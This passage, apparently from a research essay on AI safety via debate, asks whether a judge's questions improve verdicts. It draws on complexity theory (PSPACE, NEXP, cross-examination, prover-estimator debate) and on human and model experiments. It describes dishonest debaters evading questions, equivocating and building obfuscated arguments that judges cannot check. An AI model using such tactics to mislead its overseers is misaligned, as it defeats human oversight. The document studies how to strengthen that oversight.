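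By this standard, most of the questions in the NYU consultancies were requests for clarification, because a clever consultant could answer them without any fixed risk of exposure. A demand for a particular passage is different because the consultant can't invent a verified quotation. NYU judges sometimes chose passages almost blindly. The judge of *The Cool War*, for example, requested the first and last 500 characters of the story. But the average story in the study was 27,700 characters long, and a consultant could quote only 500 per turn. A judge with no idea where to look would need about 55 turns to be sure of seeing a particular line, whereas an opposing debater could quote it in its opening statement.

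## Whether an opponent's challenges can replace the judge's questions

An opponent who knows the story can save the judge a long search for a single line. To study how much of the judge's work an opponent can do, researchers can use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a computer program of limited speed, let far more powerful debaters advise it, and work out which problems it can decide correctly. If the program can decide additional problems when it is allowed to ask questions, an opponent's challenges can't fully replace those questions.

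In these models the judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The debaters, called provers in this literature, have unlimited computing power.

### One expert, with and without questions

A judge who only reads what a single prover writes can settle the problems in the class *NP*, where every correct "yes" has a proof short enough for the judge to check. For example, finding a plan that seats several hundred guests so that no enemies share a table may be very hard, but checking a finished plan is easy. Irving and colleagues compare this arrangement to training a single model on human ratings.

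Some problems seem to have no proof of that kind. A written proof that the first player can win a game of Go would have to cover every possible reply, which would make it too long for anyone to read. With a limit on the number of turns, this problem belongs to *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who tosses coins and questions the prover can settle every problem in PSPACE. Adi Shamir proved this around 1990, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, counts it among the most acclaimed results in the field.

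The judge needs the coins because, if its questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could predict them all and write out the conversation in advance, and the judge would just be reading a written proof. Random questions work because the judge first turns the claim into a statement about a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who has lied about one will almost certainly have to lie again when the judge asks for its value at a random point. This continues until the prover lies about a value that the judge can calculate.

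Questions make a great difference when there is a single expert, but this method needs the standard of judgement written out as a formula. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls adapting it to human judgement implausible, because that would in effect require reading the code that implements the judgement. A person who questions one model about whether an essay is fair therefore doesn't have the method's guarantee.

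### An opponent and a silent judge

In 1981, Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved that a judge who never speaks can also settle exactly the problems in PSPACE by reading an exchange between two opposed provers who take turns. Irving and colleagues based their theoretical case for debate on this theorem.

In a small example game, Alice claims that the following statement is true, and Bob claims that it is false. Each letter stands for 0 or 1.

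*There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that x or y is 1, and y and z are different.*

Alice chooses a value wherever the statement has "there is", and Bob chooses wherever it has "for every". So Alice picks *x*, Bob picks *y*, and Alice picks *z*. The judge reads the three digits and checks the two conditions. Alice can always win by setting *x* to 1 and making *z* the opposite of Bob's *y*.

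If Alice has to choose *z* before Bob chooses *y*, the statement becomes "there are an *x* and a *z* such that, for every *y*…", which is false, and Bob wins by copying her *z*. In both versions, whoever is right has a winning reply to anything the other side does, so one well-played game is enough to show whether the statement is true. With 100 letters there would be 2<sup>100</sup> possible games, but the judge would still read only 100 digits.

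A computer could solve such a game without any debaters by trying every line of play in turn and erasing each before starting the next. This might take an extremely long time, but it needs only enough memory for one game, so solving these games is always within PSPACE.

An opponent's challenges also cover all of PSPACE, because debaters can narrow a very long calculation by repeatedly cutting it in half. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499, with 41,538 in the lower half of the range and 36,961 in the upper half. Her two figures add up to a wrong total, so at least one of them must be wrong. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 36,960 and points to it. Alice then has to split that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge checks some additions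 along the way and then tests whether that number is prime.

Each time Bob picks a half, he makes Alice defend the part that is wrong, as a good question from the judge would. But a judge who doesn't know the true counts would have to choose halves at random, and would reach the one miscounted number only about once in a million attempts.

In theory, then, an opponent can fully replace the questions a judge would put to a single expert. Feigenbaum describes a related result by Christos Papadimitriou, who showed that games in which one of the two players moves at random also correspond exactly to PSPACE.

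### Questions asked in private

A judge's questions don't change this result if both debaters hear everything. When the questions follow a fixed rule, the debaters can work them out themselves. If the judge tosses coins in the open, the debaters can't predict the questions, but Feigenbaum's survey shows that games in which both players see everything can still decide only problems in PSPACE.

The result changes if the judge can question each debater separately. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, call this arrangement a *refereed game*, in which the judge exchanges private messages with two provers, one of whom is honest. They attribute the results on what such a judge can decide to Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian's "Making Games Short" (1997). With one round of private questions, the judge can still decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. With a polynomial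 number of rounds, the judge can decide the problems in *EXP*, the class that a computer can solve in exponential time with no separate limit on memory. One example is finding perfect play in chess on ever larger boards, with no limit on the number of moves.

*Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Feigenbaum and Gutoski, 2010) reports the same results. Gutoski explains that refereed games were known from earlier algorithms for zero-sum games to decide only problems in EXP, and that Feige and Kilian proved they can decide every problem in EXP. The power of games with a small fixed number of turns, beyond a single question and answer, was still an open problem when Gutoski wrote.

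Privacy matters for much the same reason that hidden cards make poker different from chess. A chess player can judge a position without considering how else the game might have gone. In poker, a bluff works only if the player would make the same bet with a strong hand, so the value of a move depends on what the player would do in other situations that look identical to the opponent. Solving such a game requires comparing whole strategies, so trying one line of play at a time and erasing it no longer works.

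When the judge questions a debater in private, the debater can't adapt its answer to what the other side has said. In the story of the landing beacon, the job debater could explain away Dunning's three reports because it had seen its opponent quote them. If the judge had asked it in private whether Dunning had told anyone about the ice, it would have had to answer without knowing what the ice debater had quoted. Denying any warning would have been risky, and mentioning the reports would have helped the other side.

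Private questions can also make an exchange much shorter. Kol and Raz consider someone who gives a long computation to two competing cloud companies, at least one of them reliable. If the computation has *d* layers, one round of questions needs messages whose total length is roughly proportional to *d*. With *r* rounds, this falls to roughly

*d*<sup>1/*r*</sup>

leaving out factors that grow much more slowly. For a million layers, the length falls from something like 1,000,000 units in one round to 1,000 in two and 100 in three. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, use competing provers for another purpose, to help a learner check claims about the properties of opaque models.

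The judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues asked their questions openly. In theory, such questions add nothing to what an ideal opponent would contribute, but the theory assumes that the debaters know exactly how the judge will decide. A real debater may not know that the judge has misunderstood the arms sale or prefers swimming to climbing mountains, and the judge can reveal this by asking a question openly. The theorems leave out the uncertainty that makes such clarification useful, so they don't refute the argument that judges should take part to clear up ambiguity.

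### Cross-examination by the other debater

Debaters can also question each other without the judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI came to this idea in the second half of 2019. The team ran debates between people about problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing questions. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. In each debate, one person argued honestly for the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

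At first, the debaters wrote freely, and the researchers planned to show their exchanges to crowd workers. They suspected that judges and debaters needed more contact, so they brought in more capable judges who could interact with the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the method didn't work reliably. The judges' questions weren't enough to stop evasion, but they may still have helped, since the team gives no accuracy figures and made no controlled comparison.

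The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or complain that it was too vague. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater understood the question, but asked what "density varying" meant and added another question to take control of the discussion. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

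The team then required each round to focus on one disputed claim from the round before, which made a different problem more visible. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water once the air has gone, or the ice together with the air, whose total displacement doesn't change. The argument needs one meaning for one step and the other for the next, and the debater could switch to whichever suited the step under attack. Pointing this out within 250 characters often didn't convince a judge who found the physics confusing.

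The team's solution was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater put a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of its opponent from when the opponent made the disputed claim. The copy has no information about what happened later and can't communicate with other copies. The questioner can ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask copies of the dishonest debater whether "displacement" covered the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the copies usually say the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they usually include the air, it attacks the claim that displacement rises. If their answers conflict, it shows the judge the contradiction. A judge could ask the same question during the debate, but by then the dishonest debater would know which meaning it needed. In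 cross-examination, as in a refereed game, the usefulness of an answer depends more on what the answering debater doesn't know than on who asks the question.

Barnes and colleagues report that, in theory, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class like NP except that the proof of a correct "yes" may be exponentially long. Ordinary debate falls short because halving a calculation requires Alice to describe its state at the midpoint. If that state is too large to write down, she has to describe it vaguely, and she can then interpret the description one way when defending the first half and another way when defending the second. Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice for any single detail of the state. She must then either stick to one version, in which Bob can find the error, or contradict herself.

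Related results in complexity theory make this plausible. Gutoski notes that a judge who questions several cooperating provers can decide any problem in NEXP if the provers can't talk to one another, just as police learn more by interviewing suspects in separate rooms. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, studied games whose players have *imperfect recall*, meaning they can't remember everything that has happened. A copy that has seen only the start of a debate is in a similar position. When only the player arguing for "yes" has imperfect recall, these games can decide exactly the problems in NEXP.

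It is much less clear how much cross-examination helps real debaters. Barnes and colleagues say that it seemed to help in several examples, but they give no figures. They also suspect that the game has no stable solution, because each debater would want to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, while still agreeing with its own earlier copies. They compare this to a version of rock-paper-scissors played by two teams of two, where all four players think alike and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Training might therefore never settle down. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the difference between reaching NP and reaching NEXP may be very small in practice.

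### How much a silent judge has to read

In a simpler kind of cross-examination, which requires no copies or answers, one debater writes out all its working and the other points to a single wrong step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use this method to work out how little of a debate the judge has to read.

The *Debate Query Complexity* of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to reach the right verdict, provided that the honest debater plays well. The count includes bits of both the problem and the debate. The debate can be any length, since unread text isn't counted.

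Suppose a circuit can solve the problem. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in two bits and puts out one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If *size* is the number of gates, the judge never needs to read more than

log₂(*size*) + 3

bits. The proof is a short debate in which Alice claims that the answer is 0 and Bob claims that it is 1:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
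2. Bob gives the number of one gate whose output, as Alice wrote it, doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂(*size*) bits. The judge then reads three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

If the right answer is 1, Alice can't write a list that ends in 0 and is correct at every gate, because correct steps would lead to 1. Bob can therefore always find a gate with a wrong value. If she writes 1 as the final output instead, she contradicts her claim that the answer is 0, and Bob points to that. If the right answer is 0, an honest Alice makes no errors, and any gate that Bob names will pass the check.

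In a circuit with 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) gates, the gate number takes 10 bits, and the judge reads 13 bits in all. In a circuit about a thousand times larger, with 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) gates, the judge reads 23 bits. Without Bob, a judge who checked a thousand gates at random would have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one bad gate among a million.

This judge decides what to read but never speaks. Bob's gate number shows the judge where to look in Alice's list, and neither debater learns what the judge has read. The procedure works on a finished transcript, so it is a form of end-only judging in which Bob's gate number replaces the judge's question.

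Brown-Cohen and colleagues also apply the method to the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step that a polynomial-time judge would take in deciding it, and Bob points to a step that she got wrong. The real judge then has to check only that step. They use this to prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's length is enough for every problem in PSPACE. (Strictly, the result concerns PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the computer also receives a fixed hint for each length of problem.)

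The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can follow only about a million different paths through the text. If the answer could depend on any one of a million input bits, the judge therefore needs to read at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough for a million input bits, whatever the problem, but their theorems give 20 only as the minimum. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the upper limit would be 43.

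Tossing coins reduces the number of bits this judge must read by at most about three, if the chance of error may not exceed one third. This does not contradict an older result in Feigenbaum's survey, in which a judge who tosses coins reads only a constant number of bits from a debate of any length. The older result doesn't count the bits the judge reads from the original problem, and it requires the debaters to write in a special code that spreads the effect of any error across the text.

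A step in an argument about icebergs may be harder to check than a gate, whose inputs and output have only one meaning. Barnes and colleagues warn that a small piece of an argument tends to become ambiguous when separated from the text that made its meaning clear. A person who sees only the disputed step may need to read much more, or ask what a word means, before deciding whether the step follows.

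### When neither debater can find the flaw

All these methods depend on Bob finding where Alice went wrong. He always can with unlimited computing power, but a real model may fail to. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was fairly sure that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one would squirt further. As the honest debater, she believed this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

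One debater can easily produce a false argument whose flaw the other would need far more computing power to find. Researchers now call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Such an argument is worse than an ordinary lie because the dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either.

The counting game shows how this defeats halving. Suppose the range of numbers is so large that the debaters can count exactly only within a single block, 1/1,024 of the range, and must estimate anything larger. Both know the true total from another source. Alice claims a slightly higher total and spreads the excess across the parts so that every figure looks reasonable. Bob knows that the total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error, so he has to guess. If eight of the 1,024 blocks end up with false counts, ten rounds of guessing have a 1 in 128 chance of leading him to one of them.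 Otherwise, the judge checks a correct count and rules for Alice.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 as a way round this. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice must then pick one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. If she doesn't know where the flaw is, she will struggle to show that Bob's estimates are wrong.

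The method works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also points out that Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on how Alice cheats, which would make the strategy harder to learn in training.

The protocol in that paper handles the same class of arguments without asking Bob for estimates. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. If she claims that 66 do, and the true number is below 50, then at least 17 of her 66 are false, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she claims only 50, a single false paper would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. In that case, the protocol lets him object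 that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

The same process can continue through several levels, with Alice breaking down whichever claim Bob picks. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each of three levels, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least one in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times reduces Alice's chance of escaping detection to roughly 5 percent. Checking every claim at the bottom would take 99 × 99 × 99 judgements, or nearly a million.

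The paper also has a result that bears directly on whether the judge's questions would help. It treats the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker, who can see Alice's entire breakdown of the argument and discuss it with her without restriction. Let *ρ* measure how sensitive each step is to errors (it is about 4 in the example of the papers), and let *d* be the number of levels. To be right with probability 1 − *ε*, the checker still needs at least

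(1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>

human judgements on claims at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 5 percent chance of error, that is at least 58, however many questions the judge asks. The difficulty is that nobody in the debate knows where the flaw is, so no question can bring it out.

This theorem assumes that the only way to learn what a person would decide is to ask them. It also takes Alice's breakdown of the argument as given, whereas a judge might ask for a different argument that is easier to check. In the debate about the pipes, such a question could have brought out the point about perpetual motion, which is much easier to check than the flawed Bernoulli argument. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on such requests, because the judge would then have to weigh two whole arguments against each other. They thought deciding one small claim was more likely to work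 in fields the judge doesn't understand.

The theorems also assume that the debaters play as well as possible. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models would need as little reading as their theory predicts, and whether the results hold if the debaters can't see how the judge works.

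Finally, the theorems assume a sound judge, which is especially important when the verdict depends on a single step. Suppose a judge assesses 99.9 percent of individual steps correctly. In a correct argument with a million steps, this judge would wrongly reject about a thousand, and a dishonest Bob needs to find only one of them. If the judge would reject that step because of an unfamiliar term, asking Alice what the term means could prevent the mistake, whereas a silent judge would rule for Bob.

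## Whether the judge's questions make verdicts more accurate

A judge who asks what a term means can avoid a mistake that a silent judge would make. To find out how often this happens, researchers can let some judges question the debaters, keep others silent, and compare the verdicts. Khan and colleagues did this with human judges and found that those who could ask questions and those who only read were equally accurate, at about 88 percent.

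### Silent and questioning judges

The researchers hired 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a trial period, choosing them by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, without using the answer key. Over four weeks, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about stories they had not read. Each question appeared in two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy, but no judge worked on the same story twice.

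GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers used the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. In half of the debates, the judge said nothing until the end, and in the other half the judge could write to the debaters between the three rounds. After training, the judges never found out whether their verdicts were right, so they had little chance to learn which questions worked.

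Khan and colleagues call the result surprising, because a judge who can speak can point the debate at whatever they are most unsure about.

In the consultancy experiments, somebody always questioned the consultant, either GPT-4-Turbo in the "static" version or the human judge in the interactive version. Comparing the two shows whether people's own questions work better than a model's, but not what happens when nobody asks questions. The researchers found no significant difference. People who read a model's questioning seem to judge about as well as people who ask the questions themselves, so a developer might be able to have a model do the questioning.

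There is weak evidence that people's own questions helped slightly. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, but more clearly in the static one (*p* = 0.001) than in the interactive one (*p* = 0.048). If the researchers used an ordinary comparison of two proportions, the gaps were roughly 11 and 7 percentage points. Debate accuracy was the same in both versions, so consultancy accuracy would have been about four points higher when people asked their own questions, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

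### How large a benefit the experiment could have missed

Finding no difference doesn't mean that questions have no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Khan and colleagues divided the verdicts about equally among the four formats, which makes roughly 238 for each. At 88 percent accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 238) ≈ 0.058

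or about six points either way, at the usual 95 percent level. Silent judges were wrong in 12 debates out of 100. The data are therefore compatible with questions preventing half of those mistakes, and also with questions causing half as many again.

This calculation treats every verdict as independent, although the same 21 people judged the same 47 questions. Some of the resulting error cancels out. A hard question lowers accuracy for silent and questioning judges alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison between them. The problem is that questions may help with some stories and do harm with others, and 47 stories are a small sample of those effects. Each question received about five verdicts in each format. If verdicts on the same question in the same format had a correlation of 0.2, beyond what the question's general difficulty explains, the variance would grow by a factor of

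1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

and the margin would widen from about six points to eight. The correlation is invented, but even a modest one makes a noticeable difference.

A realistic benefit might well be smaller than this. If questions prevented one wrong verdict in three, accuracy would rise from 88 to 92 percent. Even if the verdicts were independent, an experiment of this size would have only about a 30 percent chance of producing a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take nearly 900 verdicts in each format, almost four times as many as the researchers had.

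There was also limited room for improvement. When the researchers pooled several verdicts on each question, accuracy reached 95 to 98 percent, so it was usually possible to find the right answer, and even ideal questioning could have added perhaps ten percentage points. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that two chances to speak would remove nearly all the mistakes, but it provides little evidence on whether they would remove a third of them.

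Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller trials before the main test, and the combined results of all eight, from 3,315 verdicts, were similar to those of the main test. The earlier trials add limited evidence on whether questioning helps, because only one of them, with 567 verdicts on 32 questions, included both silent and questioning judges. Five had only silent judges and one had only questioning judges, and each trial used different questions.

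### Questions from model judges

With models as judges, the researchers could use debates on 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, and several models then judged the same transcripts. None of them was more accurate than on debates without a judge's questions, and overall accuracy fell.

For GPT-4-Turbo, this tests whether a judge model benefits from asking its own questions. The weaker models read questions that GPT-4-Turbo had asked, which might not have been the ones they needed. Their results are closer to a test of whether a judge benefits from reading a transcript that includes another judge's questions. They suggest that such a transcript is no better than an ordinary debate, and may be worse.

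Elasky and colleagues tested judge questions again with a much newer model, Qwen3.5-122B, and found no significant effect on accuracy in preliminary experiments. They left questions out of their main study for simplicity. This only weakly supports the earlier result. They give no figures, and they mention the tests while describing consultancy, so the finding may not apply to debate.

### Whether extra rounds help

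A judge's question helps partly because it makes the debaters say more. If judges were short of information, longer debates should also help, even when the judge asks nothing.

When the judge is a model, its questions generally don't make verdicts more accurate. Khan and colleagues saw no gain beyond the second round, but still used three in their main experiments. A debater needs the second round to criticise its opponent and the third to defend itself, and three rounds gave a human judge two chances to speak. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* similarly reports that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, across a wider range of tasks that included mathematics, programming and questions about images.

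Those debaters had no training in debate, so they may not have known how to use the extra turns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested debaters that did have such training, one model trained for two-turn debates and another for single-turn debates. Judges were equally accurate with both, although they had more to read in the longer debates. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals changed few verdicts.

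People may make better use of later rounds. Sixteen of the judges in Khan and colleagues' study answered a survey partway through the trials, and none said they usually decided after the first round. Seven of the 16 thought more than three rounds would be useful, but judges who want more rounds may not judge any better with them.

In consultancy, Khan and colleagues' judge models became more accurate as the number of rounds increased, and consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. The researchers suspect that judges grew less inclined to go along with the consultant over time. Consultants defending right answers also became less persuasive, so some of the effect was general distrust. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant effect of rounds in consultancy, so the benefit may depend on the models or the task. Still, if continued questioning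 helps anywhere, it seems to help when the judge faces a single expert.

### Other experiments with people

Several other studies have let people question AI or human experts, but none compared judges who asked questions with judges who stayed silent in the same kind of debate. These studies can still show whether debate can work without questions and how much protection questions give.

Michael and colleagues recorded 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people at NYU. Judges were right in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the consultancies. Judges could ask questions in both formats, so the ten-point gap measures the effect of adding an opponent and doesn't show whether questions help. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the team collected debates from February to August 2023 but only developed the consultancy format in June, and the participants changed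 over those months.

Two earlier experiments in which judges could not ask questions had failed, so the NYU result looks like evidence that questions help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions from the same reading test. Each writer wrote one argument of up to 500 characters and chose one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. Workers were most accurate with the quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with only the story. The arguments had no clear effect.

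Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they had writers produce a counter-argument to each argument. They also used more careful judges, the best 16 of 32 in a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, and let them abstain if they were unsure. Judges answered correctly 74.8 percent of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8 percent with the arguments as well, and 72.2 percent after the counter-arguments. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75 percent sure, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

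These experiments also measure something different from the NYU debates. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who can search the story and who get about three-quarters of the answers right without them. The NYU judges could not see the story, and in 91 percent of the debates they started with a credence between 45 and 55 percent, so they had far more to gain from what the debaters told them.

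Khan and colleagues ran silent debates that help separate these differences. Their judges could not see the story and asked no questions, yet they were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Debate can therefore work well without questions when the judge has no other access to the evidence. The hidden story seems to explain the later debates' success better than the judge's turn does, although those debates also had more rounds.

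*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* moved from fiction to factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates with GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 consultancies. A later version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports a lead of 4 to 10 percent for debate over consultancy.

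As in the NYU study, judges could ask questions in both formats, so debate's lead over consultancy comes from having an opposing debater. Questions gave judges little protection against a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 140 consultancies of this kind, the judge began with the right answer. After three rounds in which they could challenge the consultant, only 49.3 percent of these judges still had it.

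People who silently read finished debates in Carro and colleagues' study gained 16 points, while people who questioned debaters about COVID-19 in another study gained 7. This doesn't show that silence works better, because Carro and colleagues chose obscure scientific topics and arranged for about half of their participants to start with a false belief, which left more errors to correct. Their debaters were also copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than the GPT-4o used in the COVID-19 debates.

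The result for silent readers is also imprecise. Their correct answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, or 57.6 percent, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The people who questioned a single consultant finished nine points lower, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that silent readers improve, but much weaker evidence that they end up more accurate than people who question one consultant.

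Researchers at NYU also tried debates in which the judge lacked a skill, not just access to a text. They showed people who could not program a short piece of code and asked which of two outputs it would produce. In each of two pilots, five people judged a total of ten debates and ten consultancies and could use a search engine. The team then dropped the project. On easy problems, the models argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could tell they were wrong even in consultancy, and on harder ones both sides made too many mistakes. The pilots are far too small to measure the effect of questions, and judges hardly need good questions when a model argues badly for a wrong answer.

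### Why questions might not have helped

One possible reason is that the debaters already raise whatever the judge would have asked about, which is the argument for keeping the judge silent. The transcripts only partly support this. Khan and colleagues traced most wrong debate verdicts to badly chosen quotations, so a question could often have brought out something the debaters had not.

A newer experiment also suggests that debaters don't reliably find the point that matters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models to work together to find the *crux* of their disagreement, the premise or step it depends on. Each model could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge model was right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after ordinary debates on the same expert-level tests. The judge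 didn't have to ask for the crux, so changing the debaters' instructions might provide some of the benefit of a judge's questions. But some of the gain may come from letting a mistaken model switch answers, so that the judge doesn't have to choose. The researchers also assume that the models are generally trying to reason honestly, whereas the main reason for using debate is that they might not be.

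Debaters' failure to answer good questions from the judges can't explain much of the result. Khan and colleagues recorded this as a cause in 5 percent of the wrong debate verdicts. Judges were wrong in about 57 debates, so this amounts to about three verdicts, all of which must have come from the 238 or so debates in which the judge could ask questions. If the debaters had answered and the judges had then chosen correctly, accuracy in those debates would have risen by only about one percentage point.

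A debater can also reply to a question without giving the judge anything new. A common complaint about the GPT-4 debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues was that judges struggled to get new quotations from them. In debates between copies of GPT-4, 35 percent of the quoted text repeated something a debater had already quoted, compared with 3 percent in debates between people. Judges of the AI debates were right 78 percent of the time, six points less than with human debaters, although they could ask questions just as freely. Khan and colleagues also noticed their debaters repeating old quotations. Questions might therefore help more with debaters who search the story again when asked. But such debaters would probably also find more of the evidence unprompted, so questions would bring out less that was new.

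The judges' questions may have been poor. A judge who has not read the story must guess what they are missing, and judges in Khan and colleagues' debates had only two chances to do so. People struggled to draw evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and they did no better in consultancy when they asked their own questions than when they read a model's, which suggests that asking good questions is hard. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some judges questions written by a person who knows the story. If accuracy rose, the judges' own questions would be the problem; otherwise, better questions would not be worth pursuing, at least for debates of this kind.

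A good question doesn't help if the judge misreads the answer. In the programming pilots, one judge repeatedly asked a consultant to justify its output, and the consultant appealed to the code's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. The judge correctly took this as a sign of a false answer. Another judge, who was not very confident, believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. That consultant was right, but a lying consultant could have been just as consistent.

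Judge models can have a more basic problem: they don't check what they read. Elasky and colleagues found that when a small OpenAI model judged a larger one, it worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct consultancy verdicts, but in only 16 to 31 percent once a critic had joined the exchange. The judge had begun to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A judge like this would gain little from asking for more testimony. However, the stronger judges in the same study checked most claims whether or not there was a critic.

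Most of the evidence fits the explanation that quotations decide these debates. Of the judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also tried debates in which models could quote the story but not argue about it, and judge models became much more accurate, because quotations helped the right answer more than the wrong one, while arguments did the opposite. Parrish and colleagues' workers did best with quotations alone. If a verdict depends mainly on whether the right passage appears, clarifying the arguments won't change much. A question can help only by getting a debater to quote that passage, which a debater who wants to win already has a reason to do.

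Sometimes no passage in the story directly supports the right answer. In 26 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, the right answer was difficult to show with quotations, and in 14 percent it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. A judge can ask a debater to spell out an inference, but questions can't produce evidence that the story doesn't contain.

If this explanation is right, the judge's questions could matter more when the judge has to follow a line of reasoning, or when the right answer depends on what the judge wants. The reading test involves little of either, especially since Khan and colleagues kept only test questions that careful readers had all found unambiguous.

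But questions may not be enough when the reasoning is hard, as the OpenAI team found with its debates about physics.

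## How speaking and deciding along the way affects human judges

In the NYU experiment, judges who took part in a debate asked questions, but they also reported a credence on every turn and decided when to stop. Making these smaller decisions might have changed their final one, even if the debaters had written the same words.

### Stopping too soon

Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each of the roughly 24 wrong verdicts in their debates between people. In 25 percent of these cases, or about six, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8 percent, or about two, the judge changed sides and ended the debate on the same turn. The figures for consultancy were 8 and 4 percent.

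Stopping after one round is especially risky in a debate because the judge has read two speeches that nobody has answered. A judge who changes sides and stops immediately has a similar problem, because neither debater has had a chance to challenge the new reasoning.

The researchers suggest making the judge wait at least one more round after the opening statements, and again whenever the judge switches sides. The first wait would let the debaters answer each other. During the second, both debaters would see the judge's new credence and any reasons the judge gave, and the one who had just lost the judge's support could respond. The researchers also suggest rewarding judges more for being right.

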